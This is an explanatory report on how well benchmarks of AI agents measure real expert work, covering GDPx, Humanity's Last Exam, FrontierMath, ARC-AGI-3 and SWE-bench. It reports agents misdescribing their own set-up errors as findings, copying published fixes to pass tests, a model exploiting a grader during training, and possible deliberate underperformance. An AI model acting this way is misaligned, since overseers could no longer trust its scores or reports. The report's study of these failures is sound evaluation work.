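Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing company, runs its own version of the benchmark, GDPval-AA. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares models' work in pairs on 220 tasks, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess. In about August 2026, *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gave Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on GDPval-AA v2 and 1720 on AA-Briefcase, a second benchmark of knowledge work by agents. Newer models have probably passed both ratings.

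On the usual Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win this share of comparisons:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Opus 5 led Claude Fable 5 by 146 points on AA-Briefcase, so judges should prefer Opus 5's work about 70% of the time. That helps someone choose between the two models, but it is of little use for judging premise 2, because a model can win most of its comparisons and still produce work that no client would accept. GDPval-AA has the same weakness.

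APEX-Agents has a fixed standard, and its results are the most favorable to agents of any in the table. Its main limitation is that most tasks require only a short answer, so it mainly tests whether an agent can find or calculate the right fact or figure. It is a weaker test of whether the agent can produce the contract, model or slide deck that a client pays for.

### Fields chosen for their economic value

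SemiAnalysis built GDPx because it thinks that a benchmark should not give every part of the economy its due. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where very capable AI pays for itself quickly. Their benchmark therefore skips government, real estate and insurance. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* site lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies in 11 fields:

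- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- biology
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to improve AI
- alignment, meaning whether AI systems behave as people intend

Agents normally have up to eight hours for each task. The final score gives each field equal weight and averages the results of three attempts, as Under30CEO explains. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0% when the benchmark came out on November 2. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%.

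Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that at launch every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. By default, SemiAnalysis grades these two fields all or nothing. Opus 5.5's zeros in both lower its average from 14.7% over the other nine fields to 12.0% over all eleven. One finance task simulates a private equity deal in which a fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The agent has to search some 2,000 files for the facts it needs, much as a junior associate would.

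Despite these zeros, agents can do some work in finance and law. Snorkel AI also lists a benchmark on building financial models in spreadsheets, where the best agent passes 15.8% of tasks, and one on financial workflows, where the best agent passes 25.1%. An earlier copy of the list includes a legal benchmark with a top score of 46.0%. GPT-6 Astra passes more than half of the tasks in APEX-Agents, which covers banking and corporate law. Scores within the same professions therefore range from zero to over 50%, so how well agents do depends on which task they get and how strictly it is graded.

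GDPx has two weaknesses as evidence of what AI can't do. First, low scores were partly a design goal. SemiAnalysis wanted room to distinguish future models, and Kan and colleagues describe how hard it is to write tasks that current models solve less than 20% of the time. Second, the companies that supplied the tasks also sell training data to AI developers, according to Tamindir, which gives them a commercial reason to show where models still fall short.

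The other weakness is that some low scores reflect refusals. Leading models have safety classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests, and these sometimes stop the model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. When SemiAnalysis left out those three fields at launch, GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first. Kan and colleagues rated Meta's Muse Wonder Full the best available model for cybersecurity by a clear margin, and cited this as an example of how much the filters matter when choosing a model. They thought Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in biology was probably due to weaker filters. They later found that GPT-6.2 Astra's filters were weaker than its predecessor's, but the model itself refused tasks that the older filters had blocked.

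Cybersecurity and biology are also the fields where skill is most directly relevant to catastrophic harm. An agent that scores zero on a finance task has usually tried and failed, but a zero on a biology task may only mean that a filter blocked the model, in which case the score doesn't show what the model could do without the filter.

### A research organisation's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could do its own staff's jobs. It gave six models 11 tasks from its daily work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric based on what Epoch expects of an employee.

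The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Epoch tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*), even though the first two lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

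An agent can earn two thirds of the points and still fail the task, as GPT-6 Astra did in one of the October tests. It had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, but it set their token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, when its own set-up had caused them.

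In an experiment like this one, an agent could earn all of a rubric's points for code that runs, a complete set of results and a clear write-up, even though its report contained a false conclusion. Readers would be worse informed than before, and someone would have to repeat the experiment. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of the agents' work if a person had submitted it.

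Meeting 65% of the items doesn't mean the agent saves 65% of the labour, because those items may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that agents could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. A person also has to find the agent's mistakes before correcting them, which in the pilot experiment meant realising that the budget had caused the blank answers.

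Epoch's test is small and comes from a single employer. Its standard may also be stricter than it sounds, since employees' first drafts often need revision too. The choice of tasks is also biased toward work that agents can't yet do well. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once agents master them, "no model meets the standard" will remain true for a long time, even as agents take over more of the work.

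### What the failed tasks have in common

Agents often score low on tasks that involve visual software, scattered information or unwritten requirements. The evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

Visual software is the most obvious candidate, since agents had trouble with rings, floor plans and animations on the Remote Labor Index. In Agents' Last Exam, 34% of the published tasks have graphical software as their main tool, but Sun and colleagues found that agents used it much less than the tasks required and tried to do the work through scripts. The hardest tier also has the largest share of tasks that an agent can't attempt from a command line alone (18 of 38, compared with 20 of 67 in the easiest tier and 13 of 55 in the middle one).

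However, the exam is still hard without graphical software. Sun and colleagues separated out 105 tasks that an agent can attempt entirely from a command line. GPT-5.5, in the Codex harness, passed 23.3% of these, almost the same as its 24.0% on the whole exam. The same agent scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, which also consists of command-line tasks. Agents do much worse on tasks drawn from finished professional projects, like the exam's, than on tasks written for a benchmark, like Terminal-Bench's, even when they can work entirely from a command line.

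Scattered information is a better explanation for low scores in office work. Several benchmarks on Snorkel AI's list differ in how much the agent has to piece together for itself:

| Benchmark | The agent's work | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific workflows taken from researchers' own work | 68.1% |
| SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Insurance decisions from incomplete evidence in many places | 30.5% |
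| SnorkelManufacturing | Factory decisions from fragments of plant, engineering and supplier data | 27.8% |
| SnorkelFinance 2.0 | Financial work that requires gathering evidence, analysing it and following rules | 25.1% |

The pattern fits GDPx's 2,000-file finance task and the complaint that GDPval is too easy because it puts everything in the prompt. The comparison is rough because these benchmarks also differ in subject, grading and the models tested.

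Agents can sometimes search through files successfully, though. AA-AnalystAgent, another benchmark from Artificial Analysis, tests models on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, such as how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures reported by IBTimes UK. The Medicaid question specifies which figure to find. An agent in a mock company takeover also has to decide which facts matter, which probably accounts for much of the added difficulty.

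Unwritten requirements cause a similar problem. A client who orders a ring, for example, doesn't specify that the prongs should look professional. Such requirements may also explain the failures of understanding and approach in Agents' Last Exam, since a task description rarely explains what every practitioner already knows. But the exam accepts only jobs with an objectively checkable result, so its scores may overstate how well agents do professional work in general.

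Epoch's charts come closest to a direct comparison, because the organisation, model and type of product are the same in both tasks. Fable 5.1 was good enough at basic charts for Epoch to retire that task. When Hong and colleagues gave it many examples of Epoch's graphics and had it design a new one in that style, it included so much information that the chart's point was lost. Given the same task, Epoch's own designer produced a clean, simple chart.

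## How well do models answer research-level questions?

Question sets remove most of the difficulties that agents run into at work, such as having to search 2,000 files or know how the prongs of a ring should look. Everything the model needs is in the question, only one result is correct, and the answer is usually short enough for a program to check. The best models now do extremely well on some of these sets. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the hardest problems in a research mathematics benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but it fully passed only 42.6% of the revised Agents' Last Exam.

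High scores on questions make it hard to believe that agents score low on benchmarks because models can't reason at an expert level. They don't contradict premise 2 of the argument from low scores, because that premise is about long, unaided work.

### Humanity's Last Exam

According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, contributed questions to Humanity's Last Exam and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. One question, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports.

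*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam designed to be too hard for the models of the time. The organisers ran each proposed question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. About 13,000 of 70,000 submissions passed this test, Live Science reports, and reviewers cut these to 2,500. The organisers later removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web.

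Early scores were bound to be low because the test consisted of questions that models had got wrong. SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026) gives 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8% for OpenAI's o1. A model could know a great deal else and still do badly, so these single-digit scores from early 2025 were weak evidence of how far models were from expert knowledge.

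The highest published score on Humanity's Last Exam is now about 65%, for models that can search the web and run code. These tools help only moderately. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without them and 64.7% with them in April 2026, according to a summary of its test set-up, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. OpenAI later listed Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0% and its own GPT-6 Astra at 57.2%, both with tools.

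Safety filters lower some of these scores. Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions and still scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. It scored 55.5% in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, where an older Claude model answered when the filters blocked Fable 5.

Web search can inflate scores, because copies of the exam and articles about it are online. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* marks the agents whose developers say they filtered such pages out, but warns that the filtering may be incomplete.

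On the same leaderboard, the top score rose from 26.6% in February 2025 to 64.7% in April 2026. It has hardly moved since then, and errors in the answer key are one likely reason.

### Errors in the answer key

FutureHouse, a research organisation, suggested in July 2025 that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole exam with outside experts, internal reviewers and AI models. They judged 668 questions correct as released, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689.

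One faulty question was about a method for speeding up language models, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects parts of it. The question was what share of the draft the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because computer chips' calculations differ slightly. In theory the share is exactly 100%, because identical models assign the same probabilities to the text.

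Many of the 1,143 repairs affected only the written explanation, which doesn't count towards the score. But the published results allow a rough estimate of the share of questions whose wording or answer changed. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 percentage points on those questions and by 9.95 points on the whole exam, which implies that they make up about 26% of the exam (9.95 / 38.04). The same calculation for the other models gives between 24% and 29%.

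A flawless model would lose most of the marks on those faulty questions when graded against the original key. The best model in the study got 20% of them right before the corrections. If a flawless model did about as well on them and answered the other 74% of questions correctly, it would score about 79% (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.20). This maximum could be lower if many of the 689 unsettled questions are also faulty. A score of 65% is therefore much closer to the highest achievable score than it appears. Live Science reports that experts score about 90% in their own fields, which would be hard against a key with this many errors.

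The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Zhai and colleagues compared the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models, and experts then settled the disagreements. This method is good at finding questions where the models are right and the key is wrong, but it can miss questions where both are wrong.

Models also have trouble telling which of their answers are wrong. When the exam came out, calibration error, the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, was above 70% for every model Phan and colleagues tested. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 40% on the original exam and 32% on the corrected one. This is a serious weakness in long tasks, where an agent has to decide which of its own steps to check.

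Even a perfect score would not refute premise 2. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously.

### FrontierMath and open problems

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult mathematics problems, each with a definite answer that a program can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which is consistent with solving 40 of 41 problems, and several other published scores also fit a set of that size.

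Tier 4 is now *saturated*, meaning the top scores are too high to separate the best models. A near-perfect score shows that a model can reliably find the answers to problems that would challenge specialists. The grader checks only the final result, so the score doesn't show that the model can prove its answers. It also doesn't show that the model can choose a worthwhile problem.

Results from outside the benchmarks largely remove the doubt about proofs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites formally verified progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also cites a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected to the distribution of prime numbers, in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra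 helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 186 apart, improving on a bound of 240. In physics, Claude Fable 5.2 completed, largely on its own, a black-hole calculation that had been too laborious to finish in 2003, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Nobody had an answer key for these problems, so the models could not have learned the solutions in training. But we can't calculate a success rate, because there is no count of the problems that models tried and failed to solve. The solved problems also come from fields where it is unusually clear what counts as a solution.

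### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, learn how the pieces behave and plan how to win. People can solve all the games. The score also depends on efficiency, which the ARC Prize Foundation measures by comparing the number of actions the model takes with the number people take.

GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

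| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. With the provider's harness, the model did nearly as well with no extra reasoning as with the maximum, so its main handicap in the standard harness was probably that it kept losing its earlier reasoning.

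ARC Prize reports both figures because the standard harness tests all companies' models under the same conditions, while the provider's harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The provider's harness is closer to how people would use the model.

GPT-6 Astra, run with the provider's harness at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than models even after models learned to win.

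This result is harder to dismiss than a high score on written questions because the games are unfamiliar, take many steps, and require the player to discover the goal. Agents can evidently manage all of that in a small world with fixed rules. ARC Prize acknowledges that its test is narrow in scope and format, and said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove that artificial general intelligence had arrived. The games are much more orderly than a client's brief for an advertisement, because their goals are closed-ended and the same action always has the same effect.

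### Research workflows

Terminal-Bench-Science comes closer to real research. The agent works at a command line on tasks taken from scientists' own workflows, so it has to carry out a series of steps and produce a result.

Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 74.6%, compared with 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, with looser safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra probably scores about as high as Mythos 5.2. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* puts it nine points above GPT-6 Astra, which would be 77% counting from 68.1%, or 74% counting from the 64.6% that OpenAI first published. GPT-6.2 Astra also leads the independent ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence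 Index* (2026).

On this benchmark, premise 2 is no longer true. The tasks were not easy for earlier models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, scored 21.4% and 22.4%, about what GPT-5.5 scored on Agents' Last Exam. However, the benchmark covers only the part of research that an agent can do at a command line, so it does not test choosing a question, running a physical experiment or persuading other scientists.

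Models have not mastered every kind of expert question. *FrontierMat* (2026) is a set of difficult questions about materials research, and all five general-purpose models in its main analysis, including GPT-6 Astra, failed the same 129 questions. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials exam but were 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on one set of questions and still have large gaps in the same field.

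### Easy questions and the reliability floor

Humanity's First Exam, by contrast, has 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variations that change details such as the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, measuring how often a single answer was right and how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variations.

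The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and they succeeded on every family of questions at least once in four tries. When they had to be right consistently, their average fell to 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's *ceiling*, the hardest thing it can do, but don't show its *floor*, the level at which it can be relied on every time. This happens because benchmark designers keep looking for harder tasks and usually report success on one try or on the best of several. A model that fails an easy question one time in thirty looks almost perfect by those measures.

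Occasional slips would explain most of the drop from about 97% to 86%, since 0.97⁴ is about 89%. An agent that had to make 50 such judgements in a row, without being able to correct itself, would get them all right only 22% of the time. Real agents can often fix their errors, so this is a worst case.

The gap between what a model can do at least once and what it does every time also appears in technical work. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 17 programming tasks in finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures behave by dividing them into small pieces. Claude Opus 5 scored 96.5% when one success in three tries was enough, but 77.1% when all three had to succeed.

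Humanity's First Exam probably exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. Its designers kept an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results show that surprising failures still happen, but they don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general.

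### Problems with vision

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. Other benchmarks suggest that some of these failures persist across repeated attempts. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic seeing, eight models each had three tries at 2,876 items, and for 16% of the items, no model answered correctly on any try. Accuracy on counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. GPT-6 Astra was not among the eight, but a later update added it.

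*TuringSpace* (2026) tested whether models could solve interactive puzzles like those websites use to tell people from bots. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of its 375 attempts. The models could click and drag accurately, but they often misjudged depth in pictures of three-dimensional scenes. Checking their work didn't reliably help. One model tried to straighten a crooked photograph, checked the result, judged it level and submitted it while it was still tilted by three degrees.

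That kind of error limits an agent's ability to fix its own mistakes. An agent can rerun a program that crashes, but it has no reason to redo a picture that looks right to it. This may explain some of the flawed rings and floor plans on the Remote Labor Index.

### Hard questions and ordinary work

Models now give near-perfect answers to some very hard questions but still often fail at ordinary long tasks. Weak vision and occasional slips explain only part of this gap, because the best models do well on ARC-AGI-3 and Terminal-Bench-Science, which also require many steps.

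A more likely explanation is that those benchmarks make success easy to recognise. A player can tell when a move has worked, and a command-line task has a defined result. In much professional work, the agent has to decide what a good result would be and whether it has produced one. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, but in Epoch AI's pilot experiment it mistook the effects of its set-up for a finding.

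## How far can a score be from what an agent can do?

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real programming problems, when it could search the web and each project's history, and 73.0% when it could search neither. The 87.1% overstates the agent's programming skill because it copied many of its answers. Scores can also be too low. Sun and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of Agents' Last Exam in one harness (the software around the model) and 20.5% in another, so the first result understates what the model can do.

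Errors of this size matter for premise 2 of the argument from low scores, that agents fail at most long, expert work. The best agents now pass just under half of the revised Agents' Last Exam, so an error of a few points could determine whether the premise is true on that benchmark.

### Time, tools and harnesses

*Elicitation* is the effort that testers make to get a model's best performance, through tools, time, budget and instructions. The first Remote Labor Index runs involved little elicitation. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that agents had one hour for each project, although the projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and that the test machines lacked much of the relevant software. One harness ran on Linux, where Photoshop doesn't work, so agents had to use less capable programs. Another steered agents towards a separate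 video model, Veo 3, which was bad at rendering text, so an agent could fail to produce an acceptable advertisement because of Veo 3's weakness.

The poor set-up probably doesn't explain most of those early failures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4%, although the testers had added software and considerably extended the time limit before running it.

By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Claude Fable 5. The Center also added a second agent to critique the work as a demanding client would. The first agent revises until the critic approves the work or the budget is spent.

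The Center found that the critic improves results but didn't publish by how much. The best score rose from 4.17% to 15.8% with the July results, but both the models and the set-up were new, so their effects are hard to separate. Running an older model in the new set-up would show how much of the rise came from better elicitation.

APEX-Agents may have given its agents too many tools. Its harness has 79, including one for editing a document's footer, and the agent has to choose which ones to keep available. Many only wrap common Python libraries that models can probably already use directly. Brand and Burnham suspect that agents would score higher with a plain coding harness such as Claude Code, but they didn't test this.

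Several benchmarks do have results for one model in more than one harness:

| Model and benchmark | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, Agents' Last Exam | 7.2% (Codex) | 20.5% (OpenClaw) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Agents' Last Exam | 13.2% (Claude Code) | 20.4% (Cursor) |
| GPT-5.5, Agents' Last Exam | 19.1% (Droid) | 24.0% (Codex) |
| Kimi K3, Agents' Last Exam | 27.0% (Claude Code) | 28.3% (Kimi Code) |
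| GPT-6 Astra, MBABench 2.0 | 7.9% (ChatGPT) | 15.8% (Codex) |
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% (standard) | 98.6% (provider's) |

The Kimi K3 and MBABench figures come from Snorkel AI. MBABench, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets, has 101 tasks, so the gap there is between 16 passes and 8.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the harness. Pass rates varied by 16.8 percentage points when they changed only the model, compared with 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points for Opus 4.7 when they changed only the harness.

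This comparison makes the harness look less important than it is, because the models ranged from very weak to very strong. The best four differed by only 7.0 points. It also leaves out GPT-5.4, whose score varied by 13.3 points across harnesses. Among leading models, the choice of harness can matter as much as the choice of model. The best harness is also hard to guess, since OpenAI's own Codex gave the highest score for GPT-5.5 and the lowest for GPT-5.4.

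### Safety filters and weaker variants

According to Tamindir, safety filters lowered some GDPx scores. The effect could be large because each of the benchmark's 11 fields has equal weight. Suppose a model would score 20% in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, but filters reduce all three scores to zero. Its overall score would fall by 5.5 percentage points (3 × 20 / 11), nearly half of the top score at launch, 12.0%.

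Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam and refused to answer 9% of the questions. If refusals counted as wrong, and the model would have done as well on those questions as on the rest, it would have scored roughly 58% had it answered them all (53 / 0.91).

Testers may also get a different model from the one they think they are testing. Snorkel AI warns that the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic served during Agents' Last Exam may have been weaker than the full version, and that a new run might not get the full version. Fable 5 passed 25.7% of the exam, slightly less than Opus 4.8's 27.0%, but scored almost twice as high on the Remote Labor Index. Either a weaker variant or the differences between the two benchmarks would explain this.

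A model might also underperform on purpose, and its score alone would not reveal this.

### Faulty tasks

An agent can do a job correctly and still fail because the task or its grader is wrong. OpenAI looked for such errors in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

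In one problem, the hidden tests called a function named "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned. An agent that fixed the bug but gave its function another name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests covered three.

The flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark (0.594 × 138 / 500). A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so these problems may have caused most of the failures.

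For SWE-Bench Pro, estimates of the faulty share depend on what counts as a fault:

- OpenAI ran an automated check that flagged 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), while its human reviewers identified 249 (34.1%).
- An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.
- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up edition, repaired or removed 480 tasks (66%). This count includes defects that make tasks easier, such as instructions that give away part of the solution.

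Other benchmarks have similar problems. SemiAnalysis, the maker of GDPx, checked a popular coding benchmark and flagged nearly half of the tasks as broken, according to Under30CEO. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) lists 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 tasks. The benchmark's authors confirmed all 12 defects, some of which made a task impossible to solve.

An audit that examines only failed runs can make graders look harsher than they are, because it can find unfair failures but not undeserved passes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its own review of 150 failures. But *Benchmark Factory* (2026) had engineers check passes as well. They judged five of 58 verdicts on programming tasks wrong, and in all five the grader had failed an agent for omitting details that the task never specified.

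*Veritas* (2026) tested whether the graders in Agents' Last Exam accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. An AI agent read the grading code for 82 tasks and wrote answers it expected the code to misjudge. A second agent tried to refute each finding, and a finding counted only if the grader gave the predicted score. The graders for 27 of the 82 tasks made at least one of these errors. One grader gave zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

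Fewer than a third of the exam's results may be wrong, because an agent may never submit an answer that triggers a fault. The faults still give a rough upper limit on how much faulty graders could lower a score. Suppose all 27 made their tasks impossible to pass, and the same share of the whole exam was impossible. GPT-6 Astra, which scored 34.2% on version 1, would then have passed about 51% of the tasks that an agent could pass (34.2 / 0.67). The true correction must be smaller, because some of the faults let wrong answers through. Faulty graders alone are therefore unlikely to reverse premise 2 on version 1, but a much smaller correction would be enough on version 1.1, where the best agent passes 47.5%.

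### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Some benchmark designers, including those of Humanity's Last Exam and APEX-Agents, deliberately favour tasks that models get wrong. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how far this made the APEX-Agents tasks unrepresentative of real work.

Suppose an agent can do 80% of the sound tasks in a field, and experts write 1,000 draft tasks, of which 50 are faulty and impossible to pass. The agent fails 190 of the 950 sound tasks and all 50 faulty ones. If the designers keep only the tasks it failed, the agent scores zero on the resulting 240-task benchmark, even though it can do most of the field's sound tasks.

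The selection also raises the share of faulty tasks from 5% to 21% (50 / 240), because none of the filters remove impossible tasks. This may partly explain why about a quarter of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam needed changes to their wording or answer.

A low score on a benchmark like this shows that an agent can't do some tasks in the field, but not what share of the field's work those tasks make up. This problem is greatest for the models the designers used to filter tasks, and smaller for later models that fail on different tasks. The Remote Labor Index has less of this problem because its projects are jobs that clients had already paid freelancers to do.

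### Remembered and copied answers

*Contamination* is the presence of test material or answers in a model's training data or in sources it can access during the test. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems and solutions come from public software projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for material they had memorized. All three reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced the exact fix and its line numbers when given only a task's identifier.

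GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems, worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Contamination can thus partly offset faulty tasks, since a model that has memorized the answer can pass tests that reject correct solutions.

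This probably happened on SWE-Bench Pro as well. If 27.4% of its tasks were impossible, no agent could score above 72.6%, but OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%. So either agents could still pass some of the broken tasks, or they were getting answers from somewhere else.

Jain, who works at the coding-tool company Cursor, found that agents were often looking up the answers. An AI auditor read 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on the benchmark. In 57% of them, the agent had found the published fix on the web and copied it almost word for word. In 9%, it had searched the project's version history for the later change that fixed the bug. In a task from a related benchmark, an agent couldn't reproduce a bug because the installed program was too new. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and searched for the fix.

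The auditor classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs as copied. Those runs account for about 55 points of its 87.1% score, but the agent lost only 14.1 points when Jain sealed off the answers. It could therefore solve about three quarters of the problems it had copied without looking up the answers, although it may have remembered some from training. The sealed test may be slightly too strict, because it blocks legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

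Copying answers can change which model appears to be better. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own Composer 2.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 2.8 points when the answers were accessible, but trailed it by 4.5 points when Jain closed them off. Without access to the answers, Opus 4.6's score fell by less than one point, while the newer Opus 4.8's fell by 9.1 points at its highest effort setting. Scores for OpenAI's models generally fell less than those for the newer Claude models.

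Other testers have found the same behaviour. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* reports that agents on its Senior SWE-bench consistently copied fixes from newer releases in public software libraries, so Snorkel removed five tasks from the score. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because models were copying from project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

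Agents' Last Exam is better protected, because most of its tasks are private and its designers plan to replace the public ones roughly every six months. GDPval is still vulnerable to web access, because about 5% of its tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

### Cheating on the grader

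An agent can also get credit for work it hasn't done, for example if a grader accepts a generated picture, like the one GPT-5.5 submitted for the bathroom project, as a rendering of a 3D model. Agents can learn to cheat during training too. Over one weekend, a model that the AI company Poolside was training improved by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro, to about 64%. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* explains that staff became suspicious because the model hadn't improved on other benchmarks, and traced the jump to an exploit.

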